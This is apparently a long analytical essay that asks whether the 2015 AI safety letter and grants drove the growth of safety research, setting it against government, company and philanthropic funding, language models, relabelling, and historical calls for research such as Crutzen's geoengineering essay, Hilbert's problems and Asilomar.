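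Smith also wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and complained about prominent commentators from other fields, probably including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, objected to the attention given to "celebrity non-experts" and warned that exaggerated hopes could lead to disappointment and a backlash against AI research. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, quoted the Future of Life Institute's support for safety research but wanted officials to avoid alarming language. The celebrities who helped the letter get press coverage may have put off some of the researchers it was meant to persuade.

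The government similarly concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", though it recommended some research on longer-term capabilities. Amodei and colleagues were also wary of extreme scenarios, arguing that these can make discussions of accidents needlessly speculative. This probably made their list easier for sceptics to accept.

Safety in this practical sense became respectable sooner than the worry about human survival that had led some people to sign the letter. In 2020, Critch and Krueger still knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They thought sensational media coverage had deterred some academics from the subject.

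## What else could explain the growth of safety research?

Language models best explain most of the growth in safety research, because the steepest rise began soon after ChatGPT's release. The slower growth before that had several possible causes besides the letter and the grants. Between 2015 and 2019 the US military began paying for research on explainable, verifiable and attack-resistant AI, companies hired their first safety researchers, and Open Philanthropy greatly increased its giving. The letter may have led to some of these developments, so treating them all as competing explanations would be a mistake.

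### How the sums compare

The 2015 grants were small compared with later funding. The table covers only programmes with a public budget, so it leaves out most of what companies spend on their own staff.

| Money | Period | Amount | Multiple of the 2015 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 grants | 2015–2018 | about $7 million | 1 |
| DARPA, explainable AI | fiscal 2018–2020 | $62.3 million | 9 |
| DARPA, Assured Autonomy | fiscal 2018–2020 | $58.8 million | 8 |
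| DARPA, robustness against deception | fiscal 2019–2020 | $23.3 million | 3 |
| Open Philanthropy, Berkeley centre | 2016–2021 | $5.6 million | 0.8 |
| Open Philanthropy, Berkeley centre renewal | from 2021, five years | $12.0 million | 1.7 |
| Open Philanthropy, grant to OpenAI | from 2017, three years | $30 million | 4 |
| OpenAI, grants to outside researchers | announced December 2023 | $10 million | 1.4 |
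| British government, AI taskforce and institute | from 2023 | £100 million | about 18 |

The figures for DARPA, the US defence research agency, come from its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), a budget document for Congress. They cover only some years of each programme, and the 2020 amounts are what the agency requested. The British figure was an initial commitment, and not all of it went to research.

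Early funding may matter more than its size suggests. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated spending by organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. This spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The estimate assumes that recipients of the 2015 grants spent none of the money in 2015 and 37% of it, about $2.4 million, in 2016. On that assumption, the grants made up more than a third of 2016 spending and roughly 70% of that year's growth.

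This is the best financial evidence that the grants mattered, but the method of counting makes their effect look larger. A professor's research counts as safety spending in 2016 because it had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, while the same professor's research in 2014 isn't counted, even if it was much the same. Since about two thirds of the grantees' early publications extended their previous work, part of the increase must come from a change in which research AI Impacts could identify as safety research.

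The estimates also show growth that the grants can't explain. Spending nearly doubled in 2015, before the grant money had any effect, mostly because MIRI expanded and companies began to take part. AI Impacts dates the field's rapid growth from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out before the letter.

### Government programmes

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015, invited proposals in August 2016 and paid for four years of research from 2017. It wanted systems that could explain their conclusions to soldiers and analysts, because people won't use a system they don't trust. The programme cost $17.4 million in fiscal 2018 alone, more than twice the total of the 2015 grants.

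DARPA's programme probably accelerated growth in interpretability research that was already under way. The number of papers on explainable AI began rising steadily in 2016, too early for the programme's research to be the cause, but it jumped in 2018, when the programme's first results would have appeared.

In August 2017, DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a programme aimed at guaranteeing the safety of vehicles and drones that keep learning. According to the budget document, existing methods of testing and verification worked only for systems that didn't learn and that operated in well-understood surroundings. DARPA planned to fund formal verification, simulated tests, and monitors that detect when the real environment no longer resembles the training data.

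DARPA's programme could have arisen without the letter, although the priorities paper asked for much the same work. Anyone who wanted to certify a self-driving vehicle would have run into these problems, and DARPA gave breakthroughs in autonomous systems and formal methods as its starting point. The programme can't have started the revival of neural network verification, because the Reluplex verifier had appeared a few months earlier, but it may have sustained that revival.

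The third programme, on robustness against deception, was a response to research that had already boomed. When DARPA (2019) announced it, the agency described an altered stop sign that a vision system read as a 45 mph speed limit, and called this one of many recently discovered attacks. DARPA budgeted $6.1 million for the programme in its first year and requested $17.2 million for the next. This money might have contributed to thousands of later papers on adversarial examples, but it does not explain the boom that preceded it.

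If each paper cost $100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the $33 million that DARPA spent on explainability and assured autonomy in fiscal 2018 would pay for about 330 papers, and the 2015 grants would pay for 70 in all. By the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad definition, researchers around the world published an average of 5,000 safety articles a year between 2017 and 2022. At that price, neither source of money could have directly funded more than a small fraction of the total, though both could have influenced researchers they didn't fund.

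DARPA also explains little of the 25-fold rise in safety's share at the three main machine learning conferences. The project that measured this rise classed explainability and reliability separately from safety, so most of DARPA's subject matter wouldn't count as safety. And the agency can't have paid for much of the growth in China, where the number of safety articles more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024.

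Britain and the United States announced public safety institutes in November 2023, after the yearly number of safety papers had roughly doubled. The institutes may have helped growth from 2024 onwards, particularly in tests for dangerous capabilities, which are their main work. But only 55 of the 2,328 safety papers at the conferences are about such tests.

### Company safety teams

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 with the stated aim of developing AI to benefit humanity. AI Impacts estimated that at the end of 2016 OpenAI and Google Brain each had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers, and that DeepMind had three or four, most of whom had joined only at the end of that year. It based these estimates on conversations and anecdotes about hiring.

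Teams this small couldn't have written many papers, but they wrote some of the most influential ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2017 work on learning from human preferences came largely from company researchers. If those papers drew hundreds of others into the field, a dozen people in companies may have done more for its growth than programmes costing tens of millions of dollars.

Hiring also made the field seem to grow faster than it did. Several researchers moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, Bostrom's institute and similar organisations. AI Impacts assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, and noted that such a move could raise a person's measured cost about tenfold but their output by much less.

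The companies now have far larger teams, and former OpenAI employees founded another company, Anthropic, in 2021 with safety as a central aim. Yet the three companies' researchers contributed directly to at most 10% of the conference papers on safety between 2019 and 2026. Google DeepMind's researchers appeared on 107, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, and some papers may be counted more than once. Companies also publish a lot of safety research on their own websites, which these figures don't include.

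Industry funding in general doesn't seem to have been enough to make safety research grow. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examined the funding of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Safety still made up less than 1% of papers at the main machine learning conferences in 2020, and it grew rapidly only after industry's share had stopped rising. Companies' research priorities probably mattered more than how much research they funded.

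### Larger philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, became by far the largest charitable funder of safety research. It made AI risk a major priority for 2016, and that August it helped Stuart Russell start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with a grant. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) lists the grant as $5,555,550 over five years. That is $1.1 million a year, about ten times the yearly average of Russell's 2015 grant.

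The evidence that the centre depended on this money is unusually direct. Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but he had already committed most of these funds or was about to. Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce such a centre without substantial extra funding, and knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. This is the funder's own account, but it is more specific than anything known about most of the 2015 grants.

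Open Philanthropy hoped that the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and consider a career in it. It estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) gives the amount as $11,955,246 over five years. The renewal suggests that the funder was satisfied.

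Philanthropy on this scale could explain some of the growth from 2017 or 2018 onwards, since a new centre needs a year or two to recruit students and publish. It is a poor explanation for the sudden rise that began in 2023. One of the field's biggest new donors, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that paid for it. If charitable money had been the main constraint on safety research, growth might have slowed the next year, but the number of papers roughly doubled.

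### Who paid for the papers?

Acknowledgements give a more direct measure of funding. The conference project searched the full text of its safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Of these papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 credit the Future of Life Institute.

We can learn very little about the 2015 grants from the gap between 120 and 8 papers. The data begin in 2019, after the longest of those grants had ended, so many of the eight papers probably credit the institute's later programmes. A fair comparison of the two funders would also have to include papers from 2016 to 2018.

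The same data are more informative about the recent growth. A paper counts as linked here if its authors belong to one of the listed organisations or acknowledge support from one. The 2026 figures cover only papers with available text.

| | 2019 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a link | 5 | 150 | 145 |
| Papers without a link | 4 | 804 | 800 |
| Share with a link | 56% | 16% | – |

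The specialised safety organisations and their funders directly account for about 15% of the increase (145 / 945). Most of the new papers come from people outside that community. This is evidence against any explanation that relies mainly on dedicated safety funding, including the 2015 grants.

However, acknowledgements miss several kinds of support:

- Authors may leave out a funder. Gnewuch and colleagues use funding data from acknowledgements only as a lower bound, and 53% of the machine learning papers they examined have no recorded funding.
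- Money often passes through another organisation. If a foundation pays for a training programme, its students may thank only the programme.
- A grant can change someone's career years before the paper in question. A student whom Russell recruited in 2016 might now run a laboratory with public money.
- The conference project looked only at the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgements, and its researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations.

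Correcting for the last of these by adding a tenth to the 150 papers would raise the linked share in 2026 only from 16% to 17%. The influence of former students and colleagues could be much larger, but acknowledgements won't show it. They also can't show that the work needed the money, since the authors might have found it elsewhere.

### Language models

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and conference deadlines allow a fairly precise test of its effect. Submissions for ICLR 2023 had closed in September, and ICML's January deadline left little time for a new project. Only NeurIPS, with a deadline in May, gave researchers much chance to respond in 2023, whereas all three conferences did in 2024. If ChatGPT increased safety research, we would therefore expect a limited rise in 2023 and a much bigger one in 2024. The number of safety papers roughly doubled in 2023 and then nearly quadrupled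 in 2024.

Language models could have increased safety research in several ways. They gave researchers something to study, since anyone could ask a capable model for instructions to make a weapon and record whether it refused. Meta released the weights of its Llama models to researchers in February 2023, so people outside the large companies could also examine the internal workings of a fairly capable model. Companies needed methods for making their products follow instructions and avoid embarrassing answers. Many researchers also concluded that very capable AI might arrive much sooner than they had thought.

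The topics of the new papers fit this explanation. Red-teaming and safeguards account for 485 of the 2,328 safety papers, about a fifth, and in much of that work researchers try to make a language model misbehave or to stop it from misbehaving. Few people could have done this work in 2015. Research on dangerous capabilities, scheming and monitoring also grew from almost nothing.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the letter's best-known signatories, endorsed safety research in January 2015, but neither made it a main focus then. In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and explained that he had previously thought human-level systems were decades away. Bengio redirected his research towards safety the same year and has said that ChatGPT changed his mind. Seeing what the new systems could do evidently affected both of them much more than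 signing the letter did.

Language models can't explain the growth before 2020. The first sustained rise in the Scopus counts began in 2017, and the interest in value alignment and the five new organisations of 2016 came earlier. Yearly data can't separate the causes because too much happened at about that time. *Timeline of AI safety* lists, for 2016 alone, Open Philanthropy's new focus on the subject, *Concrete Problems*, the Berkeley centre, faster work at OpenAI and the Obama administration's interest. The first papers from the 2015 grants also appeared that year.

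### How much of the growth is relabelling?

Some of the apparent growth may come from researchers describing ordinary machine learning work as safety. They have more reason to do so now that companies, foundations and governments all want safety research.

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, provides evidence about how researchers measure safety. They collected many language models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. From these they computed one capability score per model, using the weighted combination of tests that best captured the differences between models. They then checked how closely each safety test followed this score:

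r = correlation(capability score, safety score)

If scores on a safety test correlate almost perfectly with general capability, a company could improve its safety results just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many popular tests, including one that measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Other tests showed little correlation or a negative one. For instance, more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

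These results show that some reported progress on safety is progress in general ability. They don't show what share of safety papers is relabelled work, because Ren and colleagues compared benchmarks and models, not papers. A high correlation also doesn't make a method useless for safety. Training on human feedback, developed partly for safety reasons, made models more helpful and better at following people's intentions.

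*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keyword searches and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the papers' 20,690 authors, 78% had written only one of them. We would expect this if many people were adding a safety angle to their usual work. But a fast-growing field also contains many students who have just published their first paper, and we can't distinguish the two groups with these data.

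The subtopics in the conference data give a very rough upper limit on how much of the growth relabelling could explain. Interpretability, alignment training and adversarial robustness make up 61% of the safety papers. All three overlap closely with ordinary machine learning, so researchers could relabel existing projects fairly easily. Another 32% concern red-teaming, safeguards, oversight, dangerous capabilities or scheming, where there was much less earlier work to relabel. Even if half of the first group were relabelled, which seems high, about 70% of the safety papers would remain. Safety's share would then have risen about 17-fold instead of 25-fold, assuming that none of the 2019 papers were relabelled.

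So relabelling probably exaggerates the recent growth without explaining most of it. It may matter more for the years just after the letter, when the numbers were small. A few professors who began calling their work safety research to win a grant could have noticeably raised the totals for 2016.

### Rival causes that may be effects of the letter

A defender of the letter could accept these other causes and argue that the letter partly produced them. Musk and Sutskever signed the letter in January and helped found OpenAI in December. DeepMind's three founders also signed it, and one of them, Mustafa Suleyman, appears with Russell on the Future of Life Institute's page for the Puerto Rico conference. Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after that conference. If the letter led these people to start teams and fund research, their work is part of its effect.

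This reply depends on the difference between a competing cause and an intermediate step. Rain and a sprinkler are competing causes of a wet lawn, since either would do it without the other. If someone turns on a tap and the tap feeds the sprinkler, the sprinkler is an intermediate step, and it would be wrong to subtract its water when working out the effect of turning the tap. In general,

total effect = a + b × c

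where a is the number of papers the letter inspired directly, b is the extra funding it caused, and c is the number of papers that each unit of funding produced.

Suppose the letter directly inspired 20 papers and raised philanthropic funding from $9 million to $10 million, and each million paid for 10 papers. The letter would then account for 20 + 1 × 10 = 30 papers. Someone who treated all philanthropy as a rival cause would credit the letter with only 20, while someone who treated it all as a result of the letter would count 120. These numbers are invented, but the real estimate also depends on b, the part of the later funding that would not have existed without the letter.

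The letter seems to have had little effect on the companies. DeepMind's founders were worried about AI risk well before 2015, and when Google bought the company in 2014 they reportedly insisted on an ethics board. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that somebody was going to build advanced AI and it would be better if Google weren't first. Musk has since said he helped found OpenAI because Larry Page, then running Google, didn't take the danger seriously. Musk gave some of these explanations years later, during a bitter dispute with OpenAI, so they may be self-serving. Still, both men cited rivalry with Google as a reason for founding OpenAI, and neither is known to have cited the letter.

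Open Philanthropy is the more promising case. It praised the Puerto Rico conference, helped fund the 2015 grants as its first large commitment to AI safety, and later gave much more to some of the same people, including Russell and Percy Liang. The grants gave it a set of researchers to choose from and some practice in judging their work. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, had been publicly debating AI risk with MIRI since 2012. The conference and the grants probably led Open Philanthropy to give a year or two earlier, or to different people. They are less likely to have determined whether it gave at all.

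The letter and the later funding may also have had a common cause. Jaan Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico conference in 2015 and led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. He was concerned about AI before either, and that concern could have led him to invest even without the conference. The same is true of Musk, who was warning publicly about AI in 2014, and of Russell, who had been calling for work on the problem before he helped write the priorities paper. Because the same few people signed the letter, paid for research and started organisations, the order of events can't show that the letter caused what came after it.

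## What happened in other fields when scientists called for research but brought no money?

Money was pledged within days of the 2015 letter, so nobody can observe what the letter would have achieved alone. In other fields, calls for research that came without funding have had mixed results. Research on cooling the planet with reflective particles began to grow rapidly within about two years of an essay by a Nobel laureate, although interest was already increasing. Conservation biologists studied some questions on a list of 100 more than others, and nobody knows whether the list itself changed what they studied. David Hilbert's 23 mathematical problems influenced what some people studied, but probably fewer people than the problems' fame suggests.

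### A hundred questions for conservation

In 2008 a group of conservation scientists and practitioners met to decide which questions, if answered, would do most to protect the world's biodiversity. Most of them worked for organisations and universities in western Europe and North America. After discussion and several rounds of voting, they settled on 100. In *One hundred questions of importance to the conservation of global biological diversity*, Sutherland, Adams and colleagues (2009) sorted these into 12 sections, including climate change, freshwater ecosystems and the impacts of conservation interventions. They expected the list to point researchers in new directions and help funders decide what to support.

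Almost ten years later, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, examined how much research each question had received. Anyone could apply the same procedure to the priorities paper:

1. The team surveyed 222 conservation scientists and practitioners. Each rated ten randomly chosen questions for relevance, from 1 to 10, and stated how familiar the topic was. This gave about 22 ratings per question. The team gave more weight to people who knew the topic, though this made almost no difference.
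2. For each question, the team wrote a keyword search and ran it in Scopus, looking for review articles published since the start of 2009. Reviews summarise earlier studies, so there are fewer of them to read. The number of reviews a search found was a good guide to the number of ordinary papers (the correlation was 0.97).
3. The team read titles and abstracts and kept the reviews that addressed the question. When a search returned more than 100 reviews, which happened for 45 questions, they checked a random 100 and scaled up. If 30 of 100 were relevant and the search had returned 400, the estimate would be 120.
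4. A question counted as a knowledge gap if its relevance was above the median and the number of reviews was below it.

The searches returned 23,611 reviews. The team assessed 6,934 of them and judged 2,142 relevant. Scaling up from this sample, they estimated an average of 53 relevant reviews per question. Twenty-one questions were knowledge gaps.

Most of the gaps fell into three groups. Respondents rated freshwater questions among the most relevant, but a separate search found 72% more publications on conserving marine biodiversity than freshwater biodiversity over the previous five years. Researchers had also neglected questions about society, such as how education and economic growth affect people's relationship with nature, and how to build lasting public support for conservation. The third group concerned whether conservation measures work, and it included three of the five least studied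 questions, even though the field spends money on such measures.

The method Jucker and colleagues used shows which questions lag behind the others, but not how well researchers took up the list as a whole. By definition, about half the questions fall below the median for research effort, however much research there has been. If relevance and effort were unrelated, about 25 of the 100 questions would count as gaps by chance. Jucker and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.29 between the two, which lowers the expected number to roughly 20. They would therefore have found about 21 gaps whether researchers had largely ignored the list or published thousands of reviews on it.

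The study also can't show whether the list changed anything, because the counts begin in 2009. Four of the ten most studied questions were about climate change, which ecologists had been working on for years and would surely have kept working on without the list. The relevance scores have a similar problem, since respondents gave higher scores to topics they knew well. As Jucker and colleagues acknowledge, researchers may work hardest on the most pressing problems, or they may think a problem is pressing because so many people already work on it.

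The assessment includes a count of citations to the list, which nobody seems to have made for the 2015 letter. By July 2016, 229 publications had cited the list, 70 of them (31%) to justify research on one of its topics. Even if the list prompted all 70, that would be less than one publication per question, compared with an average of 53 reviews per question.

This audit could test influence if it also ran the same searches for the seven or eight years before 2009 and included questions that the group considered and voted down. The rejected questions are probably the closest comparison to the chosen ones. If research on the chosen questions grew faster than research on the rejected ones after 2009, but not before, the list would be a plausible cause. The priorities paper has no known set of rejected topics, so a similar study of the 2015 letter would need comparison topics that the paper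 happened to omit.

Such a study would also have to account for differences in vocabulary, as any count of safety papers must. Most of the conservation searches required a word such as "species" or a form of "conserve", so they missed relevant work by researchers who hadn't connected it to conservation.

### Crutzen's essay on cooling the planet

The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on ozone. His 2006 paper, *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*, described a dilemma for governments. Particles from air pollution lead to more than 500,000 early deaths a year, but sulphate particles also reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases, so cleaning the air makes the planet hotter. Crutzen suggested that balloons or artillery could carry sulphur into the stratosphere, where the resulting particles last one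 or two years instead of about a week. A few per cent of the sulphur that people already emit would then have a similar cooling effect.

The essay included a calculation based on Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines that erupted in 1991 and cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C the following year. Six months after the eruption, 6 million tonnes of sulphur remained in the stratosphere and reduced the heating of the planet by an estimated 4.5 watts per square metre. Scaling this down gives

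4.5 / 6 = 0.75 watts per square metre for each million tonnes

Removing all the polluting particles would add about 1.4 watts per square metre. To cancel this, the stratosphere would have to hold 1.4 / 0.75, or about 1.9 million tonnes. Keeping it there would take 1 to 2 million tonnes a year, at a cost of $25 billion to $50 billion.

Crutzen called for research on such schemes, arguing that it "should not be tabooed", but wanted deployment only if the benefits clearly outweighed the harm. Only researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California had modelled the scheme by then, and their first study had simply dimmed the sun by 1.8% in the model. Crutzen wanted modellers to repeat this with the particles represented realistically, then study the effects on ozone and living things. Small tests in the atmosphere could follow if the modelling results were encouraging.

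Gavin (2006), in *Geo-engineering in vogue*, noted that the journal was, unusually, printing the essay with commentaries by other scientists. Mark Lawrence, who wrote one of the commentaries, recalled in SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026) that there were six, all critical.

Two studies counted publications on climate engineering, which covers both reflecting sunlight and removing carbon dioxide from the air. *A bibliometric analysis of climate engineering research* (Belter and Seidel, 2013) found 750 articles from 1988 to 2011, about 56% of them published since 2008. *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues, 2014) found 825 publications from 1971 to 2013, 193 of them only about reflecting sunlight. The table compares the yearly averages these figures imply.

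| | Before 2008 | From 2008 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting sunlight (Oldham and colleagues) | 0.9 a year (1990–2007) | 30 a year (2008–2013) | 33-fold |
| All climate engineering (Belter and Seidel) | 17 a year (1988–2007) | 105 a year (2008–2011) | 6-fold |

Research on Crutzen's subject, reflecting sunlight, grew suddenly and much faster than the field around it. Researchers published 16 papers on it in the 18 years up to 2007, and then 15 in 2008 alone. That was two years after Crutzen's call for research, about as long as one would expect a modelling study to take from the first idea to publication. Ben Kravitz, who later coordinated an international comparison of such models, recalled that in 2007 he needed only a couple of days to read every paper on geoengineering.

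The total count is weaker evidence of the essay's influence. In Oldham and colleagues' data, publications on all kinds of climate engineering rose from 21 in 2007 to 72 in 2008, but most of the increase was about removing carbon dioxide, which the essay discusses only briefly. At most 15 of the 51 additional publications were on reflecting sunlight. In May 2008, the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity also agreed to a de facto moratorium on fertilising the ocean to absorb carbon, which led to a series of news items in scientific journals.

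The 2007 figure is low partly because of the search terms. Belter and Seidel found 114 publications from 2004 to 2007 that Oldham and colleagues did not, mostly on oceans, soils and agriculture, and their series shows no dip in those years. Some of the growth was in discussion of climate engineering rather than research on it. About 30% of the articles Belter and Seidel found were reviews, editorials, letters, news and other items that don't report original research, compared with 8% to 15% in related disciplines.

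Researchers disagree about how much the essay mattered. Govindasamy Bala, a co-author of the Livermore study, told SRM360 that talking about geoengineering had been taboo and that Crutzen's sentence about taboos abruptly changed the field. Lawrence and Crutzen, in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification* (2017), also date the change to the mid-2000s, particularly after the essay and its commentaries. All three have a personal stake in the story. Ina Möller, a political scientist, pointed out that American and British research bodies and the US Defense Department were already organising workshops and reports in 2003 and 2004. She thinks these were probably at least as important as the essay, and that Crutzen's prestige made him a convenient figurehead for what followed.

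A 1992 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Crutzen cited, discussed putting reflective particles in the stratosphere, but hardly anyone took up the subject. So publishing the idea under a respected name was not enough. By 2006, emissions had kept rising despite years of climate negotiations, which Crutzen gave as his reason for writing. The continued rise may also have made researchers more willing to consider such schemes, whoever proposed them. Most likely, research would have increased anyway, and the essay made the increase earlier and sharper.

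Large sums of money can't explain the first rise, because they came later. The UN Environment Programme's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) reports that funding for research on reflecting sunlight grew from about $35 million in 2010–2014 to more than $110 million in 2020–2024. That timing makes the case easier to interpret than the 2015 letter. The early research still relied on existing salaries, computers and public grants. Among the papers that name a funder, agencies such as the US National Science Foundation appear most often.

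Researchers took up only the first part of Crutzen's plan, the modelling. The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) found that most natural science research on the subject was modelling, and described the American effort as small and uncoordinated. Four years later, UNEP still reported very little empirical work. Climate scientists can run simulations without asking permission, but even a tiny outdoor test tends to cause a public dispute.

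### Hilbert's problems

In August 1900, David Hilbert, a professor at Göttingen in Germany, presented a list of unsolved problems to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, but offered no prize for solving them. He had time for only ten in the lecture, but the printed version contained 23. They ranged from exact questions about numbers and shapes to broad projects, such as finding axioms for physics.

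Historians can show that some mathematicians worked on particular problems because they were on Hilbert's list. The tenth problem is to find a procedure that can tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Julia Robinson, an American mathematician, worked on it for decades and recalled wishing every birthday that somebody would solve it. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists, building on her work with Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam. Personal histories like these are better evidence of influence than any citation count, but they cover only a handful of people.

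The effect of Hilbert's list is harder to separate from the effect of Hilbert himself. The third problem was to find two pyramids with equal bases and heights such that nobody could cut one into finitely many pieces and rebuild the other from them. Hilbert's student Max Dehn solved it within months by identifying a quantity that stays the same however a solid is cut and rearranged, but can differ between pyramids of equal volume. Dehn might have heard about the problem in Göttingen even if Hilbert had never lectured on it in Paris. Hilbert also supervised about 70 doctorates and kept promoting some of the problems for another 30 years, which probably influenced mathematicians more than a single talk did.

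Several of Hilbert's problems were also well known before 1900, so mathematicians were going to work on them anyway. Georg Cantor had posed the first, about the sizes of infinite sets, in 1878, and the eighth includes a conjecture that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. Important topics that weren't on the list grew too. Hilbert spent much of the next decade on integral equations, which are not among the 23 problems, and Henri Poincaré was already founding the modern study of the topology of shapes.

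Judging calls for research by the famous ones would overstate how often they work, because people remember the problems that led somewhere. Each solution to one of Hilbert's problems brought new attention to his list, and his student Hermann Weyl wrote that solving one placed a mathematician in an honours class. The problems that mathematicians found too vague or uninteresting are discussed much less, as are other lists. John von Neumann, one of the most eminent mathematicians of his time, spoke about unsolved problems at the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians, and few people now remember what he proposed.

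A fairer test would compare how the number of papers on each of Hilbert's 23 problems changed after 1900 with the change for equally prominent problems he left out. This would be difficult because indexing at the time was patchy and mathematicians often worked on a problem without naming it.

### Which features went with uptake

Precise questions appear to do well partly because it is easier to see when researchers have taken them up, whether or not precision leads more researchers to do so. Dehn could settle Hilbert's third problem because it had a definite answer. The sixth problem asked for axioms for physics, and physicists and mathematicians have done a great deal of work on them, but nobody can say that the problem is finished, because Hilbert never stated what would count as a solution.

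Whether researchers already have suitable methods seems to matter more. Climate modellers could start at once on the model studies Crutzen requested first, but the outdoor tests he requested have mostly not happened. Hilbert's tenth problem was clear, but nobody could prove that no procedure would solve it until logicians defined "procedure" in the 1930s. The priorities paper fits this pattern. Value alignment, for which inverse reinforcement learning already existed, attracted new work soon after 2015, while the foundations of self-modifying systems attracted little. However, researchers choose problems they know how to attack with or without a call, so we would expect the same pattern if the letter had no effect.

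Of the three calls, only Crutzen's essay seems to have lifted a taboo, an effect that can be tied more closely to the call itself. The 2015 letter was similar in that leading researchers publicly endorsed a subject that many of their colleagues considered slightly disreputable. Safety publications also began to rise after a similar delay, though by much less. But Crutzen named the idea that people were avoiding and asked for research on it, whereas the letter was worded mildly enough that people could sign it without endorsing research on threats to human survival.

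The letter therefore had part of the third feature, and the priorities paper offered existing methods for some of its topics. Unlike *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, neither had many precise questions that a machine learning researcher could start working on immediately.

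## What happened in other fields when a call brought money or rules?

The best-known call that led to binding rules concerned genetic engineering. After a letter in 1974 and a meeting in 1975, the US government attached safety conditions to its grants for this research. The conditions quickly changed how biologists worked, but had much less effect on what they studied. Funding has had more mixed results. US spending on nanotechnology safety more than doubled in the four years after 14 researchers called for such work, but spending was already rising, and some of the problems they listed remain unsolved. The BRAIN Initiative put billions of dollars into neuroscience, but nobody has shown how much of the research depended on it.

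### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter in *Science* and two other journals. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the committee called for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment:

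- putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacterial species that don't already have that resistance
- joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy.

*Trust in Science*, which compares this episode with later debates about gene editing, notes that the first kind of experiment also included genes for bacterial toxins. The committee advised caution about a third kind, joining other animal DNA to plasmids, because much of that DNA shares sequences with tumour viruses. It also asked NIH, the US medical research agency, to arrange tests of the hazards and write guidelines.

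This request was far more precise than the 2015 letter. A biologist could tell from a sentence or two whether a planned experiment was on the list. Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but Berg later recalled that researchers everywhere kept to it. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the key technique and had a lot to gain from continuing, also signed the request.

About 150 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met near Asilomar State Beach in California in February 1975 (Greenfieldboyce, 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*). The attendees replaced the seven-month-old pause with a graded system, in which riskier experiments needed stronger precautions and only the most dangerous stayed off limits.

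NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with basic precautions, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The middle level allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to be capable of maintaining the foreign DNA in the wild. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including releasing the altered organisms into the environment.

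NIH could withdraw grants from laboratories that broke the guidelines, and other federal agencies soon adopted the same conditions. Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines, though many promised to comply.

NIH relaxed the guidelines quickly. The first big revision took effect in January 1979, and by 1982 most routine experiments with the standard laboratory bacterium were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment. One reason was a test of the kind Berg's committee had asked for. NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected, although the virus itself infects them easily. The call prompted this safety research, but there was little of it, and it mostly served to settle whether the rules were necessary.

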